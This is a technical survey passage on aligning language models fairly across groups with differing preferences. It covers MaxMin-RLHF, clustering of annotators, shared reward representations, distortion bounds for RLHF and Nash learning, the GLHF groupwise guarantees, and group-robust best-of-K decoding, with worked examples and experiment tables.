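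## Reinforcement learning against the least satisfied group's reward

A developer who wants to protect the minority's reward has to keep the groups' rewards separate until policy training begins. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, learns one reward model per group, then repeatedly trains a single policy on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. The policy isn't given the user's group, so all users who enter the same prompt get answers drawn from the same distribution, and changing it to suit one group can make it worse for another.

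### What pooling costs a distinctive group

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about ordinary RLHF, which they call an impossibility result. It uses the distance d between two groups' preferences. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing y₁. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the data, the pooled preference differs from the group's own preference by at least

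ε · (1 − η(u)), where ε = d(u, j) − max over k ≠ u of d(k, j)

and j is some other group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. In the earlier example, 80% of users pick y₁ nine times in ten and the other 20% pick it one time in ten, so the distance is 0.8. The pooled preference of 74% is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 away from the majority's preference and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 away from the minority's. A group loses more if its preferences are more distinctive or its share is smaller.

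The rest of the proof turns this difference in preferences into a difference in rewards, and then into regret. The published bound is

regret of group u ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η(u)) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

D limits the size of the features that describe a response, λ measures how well the data cover those features, and L is 1/c, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives to any response. The constant is unreliable because the proof mistakenly leaves ε · (1 − η(u)) unsquared when it squares the error in the reward, and it also omits the normalizing term Z(x). Even without these errors, the bound would be tiny for a language model, since c is close to zero. The theorem is better evidence that a group's distinctiveness and small size increase regret than it is of the amount of regret.

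The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that is linear in known features. The pooled preferences must fit a single Bradley–Terry model, but preferences pooled from different groups usually don't. The theorem also requires ε to be positive, which means group u must be further from group j than any third group is. If three groups pick y₁ 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the theorem doesn't cover the middle group. It also doesn't cover two minorities with identical tastes, even if pooling serves them badly, because ε is zero for both.

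"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. If two groups have different best policies, any shared policy leaves at least one of them with some regret. This includes the policies that MaxMin-RLHF produces, which can only divide the regret differently.

### Sorting users into groups

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method for data that come from several hidden sources:

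1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each model makes that person's recorded choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest probability.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the process converges.

Suppose one reward model gives a probability of 80% to each of seven choices an annotator made and 20% to each of the other three, while a second model gives 20% to each of the seven and 80% to each of the three. The ten choices together are 4⁴ = 256 times as probable under the first model, so the annotator is clearly assigned to the first model's group. With probabilities of 55% and 45% instead, the ratio is only 2.2, and the annotator could easily end up in the wrong group. The developer also has to choose the number of groups and record which comparisons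 came from the same person.

In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The test was easy because GPT-4 played all the users and followed the same one-sentence instruction for every member of a group, while members of real groups differ much more from one another.

Other work suggests that separating the groups helps even without maximin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) measured how often a trained system agreed with each group's judgments. With pooled training, agreement ranged from 40.3% for the worst-served group to 56.2% for the best-served. Training separate reward models for clusters of preferences reduced this gap from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Two minorities gained 27.6 and 32.8 points, while the majority gained 7.3. If the majority started at 56.2%, it became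 the worst-served group, at 63.5%.

Grouping users can also work better than modelling each one separately when each gives little feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulated 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 short movements by simulated robots. A method that repeatedly regrouped users with similar preferences did well on the average utility of the worst-off 30%. It could achieve higher welfare than methods that modelled each user separately, even when the feedback was noisy.

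### Training on the lowest reward

Once it has a reward model r_u for each group u, MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to increase that group's reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The group it targets can change from one step to the next.

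The algorithm doesn't put the reward models on a common scale, and comparisons alone can't provide one. If the minority's model happens to score every response too high, the minority may never appear worst off, in which case training would serve only the majority.

#### Oscillation and smoother weights

Training only for the group that is currently worst off can also make the policy swing back and forth. Suppose the model must choose between response A, which gives the majority a utility of 1 and the minority 0, and response C, which gives the majority 0 and the minority 1. If it gives A with probability p, the majority's average utility is p and the minority's is 1 − p, so the maximin policy has p = 0.5.

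Suppose p starts at 0.7 and each update moves it by 0.3. The minority is worst off at first, so p falls to 0.4. The majority is then worst off, so p returns to 0.7, and the cycle repeats. The worst-off group's utility alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, although a policy halfway between the two, at p = 0.55, would give both groups at least 0.45. Smaller steps narrow the swings, but near p = 0.5, chance differences between sampled responses can still determine which group appears worst off.

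The problem is less serious if a good compromise exists. Near p = 0.5, a response with a utility of 0.6 for both groups is better than either group's average, so updates for either group make it more likely.

A smoother method trains on all the groups' rewards at once and gives the worse-off groups more weight:

w(g) ∝ exp(−u_g(π) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the worst-off group. In the example, suppose each update moves p by 0.3 times the difference between the majority's weight and the minority's. With τ = 0.2, the minority starts with 88% of the weight, and p moves from 0.7 to 0.47, 0.51 and then 0.49. If τ is too small for the step size, one group gets nearly all the weight and the oscillation returns.

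These weights maximize the score from Park and colleagues that lies between the mean and the minimum, applied here to the groups' average utilities. Under the policy that maximizes this score, the lowest group utility is at most τ · log K below the maximin value, where K is the number of groups. For two groups and τ = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.14.

*APPA* (2026) uses weights of this kind, based on how well the model has matched each group's preferences so far. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested adaptive weights on Gemma-2B-it with questions from international opinion surveys. The adaptive weights produced the most equal results of the methods compared, with competitive scores for the worst-served group. But according to the paper, these survey questions may be relatively easy for a model to answer in a way that suits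 several groups.

### Experiments with MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first applied MaxMin-RLHF to the film-review test described earlier, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Users who preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the training data, and those who preferred short ones the other 20%. Ordinary RLHF had neglected brevity, but MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that pooled training can neglect a preference even when satisfying it would make the majority only slightly worse off. The test doesn't show how MaxMin-RLHF handles real conflict, because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

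The larger experiments used pairs of instructions that pull in opposite directions. In one pair, GPT-4 chose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand or the one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two |
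|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When the training data contained the majority and minority in a 2:1 ratio, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip. A developer could easily miss such poor accuracy on the minority, because at 10:1, overall accuracy on test data with the same ratio would be 69%, about the same as at 1:1.

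The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows the win rate under each group's instruction. The last four rows use a single reward model trained on different mixtures, with the first group of each pair as the majority.

| Training | For a child | For a PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
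|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF gave the worse-off group of each pair a win rate 8 to 12 points higher than the single reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture did. But the users for MaxMin-RLHF seem to have come equally from both groups, so the single reward model trained on the 1:1 mixture is a fairer comparison. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points in the three pairs. If each win rate comes from 50 independent comparisons, its standard error is about seven points, so these gains could be due to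 chance. The evidence that pooled training harms small groups is stronger than the evidence for these gains, because the minority did worse at 10:1 than at 1:1 in all three pairs.

The win rates also suggest that the groups disagreed less than their instructions imply. Two groups that rank all responses in exactly opposite orders can't both prefer the trained model more than half the time, but the model won 57.5% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged for a child and 60% when GPT-4 judged for a PhD student. Training may have improved the answers for both readers, or GPT-4 may have rewarded general quality as well as fit to the specified reader. No real users took part, and GPT-4 also supplied the training preferences, so the results measure how well the trained model satisfies GPT-4's simulation of each group.

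### When the worst-off group has little data

MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so the model for a small group is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

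Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer learns K traits, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own weights for combining them. In symbols, group u's reward parameters are

θ_u = B · w_u

where the matrix B is the same for all groups. The developer then applies maximin as before, after lowering the estimated rewards to allow for uncertainty.

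Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. For reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For maths, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores, and the rest was brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives each group's average score under its true preferences. "Separate" means MaxMin-RLHF with separate reward models, and the last row shows maximin training on the true scores.

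| Minority's share of data | Reviews, minority: separate / shared | Reviews, majority: separate / shared | Maths, minority: separate / shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.445 / 0.693 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.567 / 0.670 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.592 / 0.767 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.523 / 0.750 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
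| True scores | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.415 |

For reviews, the shared layer helped both groups at every minority share. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's gains, but the majority had the lower score with separate models. The maximin score, which is the lower of the two groups' scores, rose from 0.445 to 0.687 at a 1% minority share. For maths, where the groups' wishes conflict more directly, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less and hurt slightly at 15% and 20%. A group with enough data of its own may be better off without a layer shaped mainly by other people's preferences.

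A third experiment, on dialogue, is less favourable. The minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority cared mostly about harmlessness. The majority again had the lower scores, so a maximin method should have helped it. With a 1% minority, however, sharing lowered the majority's average score from −0.12 to −0.33 and raised the minority's from −0.04 to 0.02. The majority's win rate against the policy trained on true scores did rise slightly, from 41% to 43%.

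A developer can also collect more feedback from groups with little data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited feedback budget. Maximizing average utility can leave some groups' requirements unmet even when the budget is large enough to meet them all. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, maximizing a smooth welfare function that puts enough emphasis on low utilities gives exactly the max–min allocation.

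### How much data maximin needs

Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough to bring the policy within ε of the best maximin value with high probability. This is either the number ordinarily required to learn a good policy or the number required to identify the worst-off group, whichever is larger. The first grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error requires four times as many comparisons. The second grows with roughly 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next group, so a gap half as large requires about 16 times as many.

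The second number also grows with the number of possible responses. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a gap of Δ = 1, the formula contains a factor of more than 10¹⁷. No developer could collect that much data, but the formula only gives a sufficient amount, and far less may be enough in practice.

The theorem's way of identifying the worst-off group is also open to doubt. It relies on a lemma that this is the group whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning the policy spreads probability over the most responses. Adding five points to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its ideal policy or that policy's entropy, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. In the version published in 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine this added constant, and they rely on their assumption of bounded, linear rewards to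 make groups comparable. A group with weak preferences also tends to have a high-entropy ideal policy, so applying the lemma can mean mistaking indifference for dissatisfaction. Group DRO has a similar problem with groups whose choices are noisy.

A developer may not need to identify the worst-off group. If they know each group's average reward to within 0.01, they also know the lowest average to within 0.01, even if they can't tell which of two nearly tied groups has it.

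#### Bounds for several welfare objectives

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, prove a guarantee with no separate penalty for identifying the parties, which can be people or groups. They assume that the developer has offline data, a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, and knows which party supplied each comparison.

The introductory example has two equally large parties and three responses, A, B and C. One party's rewards for them are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three responses, so a pooled reward model may select A or C, which gives one party a reward of 0. With separate rewards, maximin and Nash welfare both select B. The theory covers only policies that always give the same response to a given prompt.

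The method first estimates all the parties' rewards together, with a shared layer similar to that of Mukherjee and colleagues. It then works out which rewards are consistent with each party's data, judges every candidate policy by the least favourable of these, and selects the policy with the highest welfare. This pessimism prevents the method from choosing a policy because of an overestimated reward in a region with little data. With high probability, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

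C* · √((r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons from the party that supplied the fewest, M the number of parties, d the number of features, r the number of shared traits, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. C* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. The same bound applies to the mean, Nash welfare and maximin, so choosing maximin doesn't make the error shrink more slowly. For Nash welfare, Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than C* · √(r/n).

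The term r² reflects the need to estimate each party's weights on the shared traits from that party's own data. The only sample size in Mukherjee and colleagues' bound on the error in each group's reward is that of the whole dataset. That can't be right for a group that supplied no comparisons, because there would be no data from which to estimate its weights.

Estimating each party's rewards separately gives an error of order √(d/n). Because of its term with M, the joint bound is better than this only if M is larger than about r² · log d. With d = 4,096 features and r = 5 traits, that is about 200 parties, ignoring constants. The bound therefore does not explain the gains that Mukherjee and colleagues found with only two groups.

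Zhong and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation of 24 parties in three clusters, with three prompts and nine possible responses to each. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The joint method had less Nash welfare regret than separate estimates at every sample size. The pooled reward model's regret stayed large even with more data and equal weight for every party, so correcting for unequal amounts of data was not enough. The policy chosen for Nash welfare also did better than the pooled policy on average and for the worst-off party.

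The guarantees still need the parties' rewards to be on a common scale. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant C₀ to every party's reward to make all rewards positive, and they point out that changing C₀ can change which policy maximizes welfare. This is true of Nash welfare but not of maximin, where adding constants can change the best policy only if the constants differ between parties.

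## Guarantees measured against each group's own best policy

Maximin raises the lowest group's utility as far as possible but provides no guarantee for the groups above it. Another kind of guarantee gives every group at least a fixed fraction of the average utility it would get from its own best fixed lottery. Suppose the best lottery for experts gives them 0.9, and the best one for beginners gives them 0.3. A model that gives both groups 0.3 satisfies maximin because nothing can raise the beginners' utility further, but the experts get only a third of their best. A model that gives the experts 0.45 and the beginners 0.15 meets a guarantee of one half for both groups but fails maximin. Minimax regret also compares each group with its own best result, but it doesn't fix in advance how much a group may lose.

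A common lottery can't provide such a guarantee to many groups. If ten groups each value a different response at 1 and all the others at 0, any common lottery gives some group at most a tenth of its best result. Guaranteeing a fraction that doesn't shrink as the number of groups grows therefore requires a group-conditioned policy. It also requires a way to estimate welfare from comparisons, which is difficult even for a single group.

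### How comparisons hide intensity

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what a developer loses by training on comparisons instead of true utilities. Welfare here means average utility, and distortion is the ratio

distortion = welfare of the best fixed lottery / welfare of the learned policy

A method's distortion is measured on the population of users for which it does worst. A distortion of 1 means that users get everything they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half.

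All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

Here β measures how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the RLHF penalty strength, which is also written β. If β is very large, people nearly always pick the response they like better, so their choices don't show how much better they like it. With perfectly consistent choices, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for voting rules that use chance.

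Inconsistent choices are more informative, because a developer who could ask one person the same question hundreds of times would learn the size of the utility gap from how often the answer changed. But if the developer gets one comparison from each of many users, they see only the average of those users' choice probabilities, and very different populations can produce the same averages.

For example, let β be 4.6, so that a response worth 1 beats a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response, while the majority rejects it only 61% of the time, because a difference of 0.1 is small. As a result, every pair of responses splits the users almost evenly.

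The special response has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other. Yet the comparisons look like coin flips whichever response is special, so even unlimited data can't identify it. If there are many responses, a developer will almost certainly miss it and get a distortion of about 2.3. Gölz and colleagues use populations of this kind to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

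F(β) = (β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

When each user provides several comparisons, the same limit applies to the standard methods and to any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One method reaches this limit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

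max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching to another policy. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of user. Each type is indifferent between most pairs but has one firm preference, and together these preferences form a cycle in which y₂ usually beats y₁, y₁ usually beats y₃, and y₃ usually beats y₂. If the types make up 31%, 34% and 34% of users, ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty always gives y₁. The Nash policy gives the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 31%. A tiny change in the population can switch RLHF from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂, but it barely changes the Nash policy.

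Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is at most F(β), whichever responses the training data compare. The result also holds when the policy has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the best lottery in the definition of distortion has to obey the same limit. For large β, their results are roughly:

| Method | Distortion, no limit on drift | Distortion, limited drift |
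|---|---|---|
| Lowest any method can guarantee | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case depends on an unusual combination of data and reference model. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the few users who prefer b make it lose slightly less often than a does. If c appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c dominate the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a.

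This does no harm if the model can give c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, and the drift limit keeps c rare, the model is mostly limited to a and b. RLHF then trains it to give b, whose average utility is 1/500 that of a. Pooled training is usually criticized for neglecting minorities, but in this example it serves a tiny minority and fails nearly everyone else.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch between the training data and the reference model causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the fitted rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to β · B, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability in the reference model. If developers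 draw the compared responses from the reference model, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. RLHF is therefore a reasonable way to serve the average user when the data match the reference model.

A policy can serve the average user well and still give a minority nothing. If 80% of users value only y₁ and 20% value only y₂, always giving y₁ maximizes average utility, so its distortion is exactly 1. Nash learning without a drift limit also gives y₁ every time, because y₁ wins a majority of comparisons. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that a response some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with measures that give bad outcomes more weight. Their framework can apply this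 weighting across annotators, but their main results apply it across the opposing responses, which doesn't protect any particular group.

### One policy for overlapping groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee from the population to every group on a list. They assume that the developer knows which groups each user belongs to, for instance from account settings or stored memory. If no user belonged to more than one group, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But a user may be a woman, a nurse and a beginner at once, and a model can give her only one lottery per prompt. Treating every combination as its own group doesn't scale, since 20 groups have more than a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

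Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. All the lotteries start at the reference model, and all the weights start equal. Each training user then supplies a single comparison:

1. The algorithm looks up the user's groups and averages those groups' lotteries, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. The result is the current policy for this user.
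2. It draws one response from the current policy and another at random from the rest, and asks which the user prefers.
3. The winner gets a score of q/(p + q) and the loser a score of −p/(p + q), where p and q are the winner's and loser's probabilities under the current policy. All other responses score zero.
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, staying within the drift limit. A group's weight rises if its lottery, as it stood before this shift, had a positive average score.

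Suppose the current policy gives the winner 20% and the loser 60%. The winner scores 0.75 and the loser −0.25. The current policy's average score is always 0, in this case 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0. A group whose lottery gives the winner 50% and the loser 10% has an average score of 0.35, so it gains weight. A group's adjustments get smaller as evidence about it accumulates.

The algorithm saves the policy before every comparison, and the final model is the average of all the saved policies. To answer a new user, the model can pick a training round at random and use the policy saved in that round.

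A fixed lottery can beat the final policy among a group's members only if it beats the group's own lottery, or if the group's own lottery beats what its members receive. The changes to the lotteries limit the first kind of advantage, and the changes to the weights limit the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group k and every fixed lottery within the drift limit satisfy

P(members prefer the fixed lottery) − P(members prefer GLHF's policy) ≤ ε_k

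The probabilities are averages over the group's members. This certifies, without any assumption about utilities, that no fixed lottery is much preferred within any group.

#### Group size and the number of groups

The error in the certificate is

ε_k = 8 · √(R · H / (T · p_k)) + 8 · R · H / (T · p_k)

where T is the number of comparisons and p_k is the group's share of users, so T · p_k is the expected number of comparisons from its members. R is m − 1 for m possible responses. If the developer compares random pairs instead of using the current policy to choose them, R is m(m − 1)/2. With 100 responses, that is 4,950 instead of 99. H is the sum of the drift limit τ and terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups.

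With six responses, six groups, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 330,000 comparisons from a group's members to guarantee that no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% within that group. If the group makes up 10% of users, the developer needs about 3.3 million comparisons in total, and if it makes up 1%, about 33 million. Adding groups requires little extra data, as long as the new groups are not smaller. Covering 6,000 groups takes only about 2.4 times as much data as covering six, because each comparison counts for every group its user belongs to.

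### From the certificate to welfare

The certificate concerns how often people prefer one policy to another, so a further step has to connect it to how much utility they get. Brodkey and colleagues take this step from Gölz and colleagues, who used it for the whole population. Write c for the difference between the chances that a response worth 1 wins and loses against a response worth 0, which is (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1). For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

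2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (β/2) · u − c · v

The left side is the chance that the response worth u wins minus the chance that it loses. Plotted against the utility gap u − v, it is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/2. If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most (β/2)(u − v). If u is smaller than v, the chance of losing exceeds the chance of winning by at least c(v − u), because the curve lies above the straight line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1. Since c is at most β/2, the inequality holds in both cases.

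Now let u be a member's utility for GLHF's response and v the same member's utility for a response from the group's best fixed lottery. Averaged over the group, the left side is at least −ε_k, by the certificate. The right side becomes an expression in two welfare levels, W_k for the policy and W*_k for the best fixed lottery. Therefore

−ε_k ≤ (β/2) · W_k − c · W*_k

which rearranges to

W_k ≥ W*_k / F(β) − 2ε_k / β

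As the data grow, ε_k shrinks to zero, and the upper bound on every group's distortion approaches F(β) = β/(2c). The table shows how this bound depends on how consistently people choose.

| β | How often a response worth 1 beats a response worth 0 | Limit on distortion | Guaranteed share of the group's best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
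| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 20% |

Consistent choices weaken the guarantee because they make it harder to tell a mild preference from a strong one. However, the error term 2ε_k/β grows as choices become less consistent (lower β). An ε_k of 0.1 reduces the guaranteed welfare by 0.02 at β = 10 and by 0.2 at β = 1.

No algorithm that sees one comparison per user can guarantee every group a better limit than F(β), even if it can choose which pairs to compare and give different users different lotteries. This is because group membership may be unrelated to preferences. Each group can then have the same mix of users as the earlier population, in which 19% value a special response that the algorithm can't identify from the comparisons.

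#### Groups that agree

The limit is much better for groups whose members want similar things. Let D_k be the gap between the average utility that members would get from their personal favourites and the utility W*_k that the best single lottery gives them. Brodkey and colleagues apply the same inequality to each member's shortfall from their favourite and obtain

W_k ≥ W*_k − ε_k / c − (F(β) − 1) · D_k

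If all members share a favourite and the drift limit lets the model give it every time, D_k is zero and the group's distortion approaches 1, however consistently members choose. Approximate agreement also helps. Suppose β is 10, members would average 0.80 if each got their own favourite, and the best single lottery gives them an average of 0.78. With unlimited data, the group gets at least 0.78 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.70, so its distortion is at most 1.11, compared with the general limit of 5.0.

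D_k can be large because the group's members disagree or because the drift limit rules out what they all want. Dividing users into groups that better predict their preferences reduces the disagreement but leaves the drift limit unchanged.

### Coffee ratings and synthetic ratings

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who worked from home. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating always won. The researchers then used the ratings of people left out of training to calculate each group's distortion.

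The other test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated the answers while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
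| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained model, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, training one lottery for everybody left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The population's favourites were unpopular with older people, women and people with less expertise. Letting the policy move further from the untrained lottery worsened the result for the worst-served group under Nash learning but improved it under GLHF. GLHF's advantage over the untrained lottery was only 0.04 for coffee. It was much larger for the answers about the sky, partly because the untrained lottery gave a third of its probability to the two wrong answers.

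GLHF's advantage over Nash learning was 0.20 for coffee, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.30 for the synthetic ratings. But Nash learning didn't use group labels, and the researchers had chosen some of the groups because their preferences differed from the population's. The tests therefore show how much using labels for these groups can help, but not whether GLHF is better than other methods that use group labels, which the experiments didn't include.

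Using the current policy to choose pairs made a smaller difference. It lowered the worst group's distortion from 1.09 to 1.08 for coffee and from 1.10 to 1.07 for the answers about the sky. In the second test, it matched the final result of random pairs after only 674 comparisons, about half the training data.

The results are much better than the theory guarantees. Perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite β, for which the limit F(β) is also infinite. In repeat tests with β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, while F(4) is 2.07. Even guaranteeing that limit requires far more data than the tests used. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula for ε_k gives about 2.5 for coffee drinkers aged 45 or over, although the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

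Like Nash welfare, distortion depends on where the utility scale starts but not on its units. Welfare of 0.50 against 0.40 is a distortion of 1.25. If every utility rises by 0.25, so that the lowest rating counts as 0.25 instead of 0, the same results become 0.75 against 0.65, a distortion of 1.15.

### Members of a group, and other prompts

A guarantee about a group's average doesn't protect each member. Suppose three equally common kinds of user, 1, 2 and 3, all value response A at 1 and response B at 0. The developer lists two groups, one containing kinds 1 and 2 and the other containing kinds 2 and 3. A policy that gives A to kind 2 and B to kinds 1 and 3 has a distortion of 2 in each group, because half the members get their favourite. The distortion for the whole population is 3, which is higher because kind 2 counts in both groups' averages. Brodkey and colleagues suggest adding a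 group that contains everyone, which extends the guarantee to the population average but still doesn't guarantee a minimum for kinds 1 and 3.

A developer can add narrower groups to the list, but their small shares soon make the error too large for the guarantee to be useful. A guarantee for single users needs other assumptions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) assumes that each user is identifiable and that everyone's rewards draw on shared traits, as in SharedRep-RLHF. Learning is then fast if users' tastes vary enough to reveal every trait that could change which response is best. GLHF does not need this shared structure. Competition between providers may also lead to a guarantee for each user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that every user gets nearly as much as from a fully aligned provider if the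 providers' interests are suitably related to the users' and the companies personalize their models. If each company must offer one anonymous policy, the same condition on interests allows outcomes in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models.

The welfare guarantee also assumes that β is the same for everyone. If β varies between 1 and 10 within a group, the same proof works but has to combine the least favourable slope from each end of the range. The limit on distortion is then 10.8, more than twice the limit when everyone in the group has a β of 10.

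The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses. The required data grow in proportion to m − 1, so a list of 1,000 responses needs about 200 times as many comparisons as a list of six. A language model can write far more than 1,000 answers to most questions. A new prompt needs a new set of comparisons, unless the developer trains a model to predict preferences on prompts it has not seen. The guarantee would then also depend on how accurate those predictions are for each group.

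## Protecting the worst-off at decoding time

The methods so far protect groups by training the model. A developer can also leave the finished model unchanged and alter only its decoding, which is how it picks its words. This requires a way to estimate how much each group would like a response, such as the separate reward models of MaxMin-RLHF. The developer can then add a group or change the objective without retraining the language model. However, every answer takes more computation, and decoding can only use responses the model is able to produce.

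### Choosing among sampled responses

In best-of-K sampling, the model writes K responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Yoon, Bankes and Son (2024), in *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models and judge each response by its lowest score. The user then sees the response y_k with the highest value of

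min over g of r_g(x, y_k)

where r_g is the reward model for group or criterion g.

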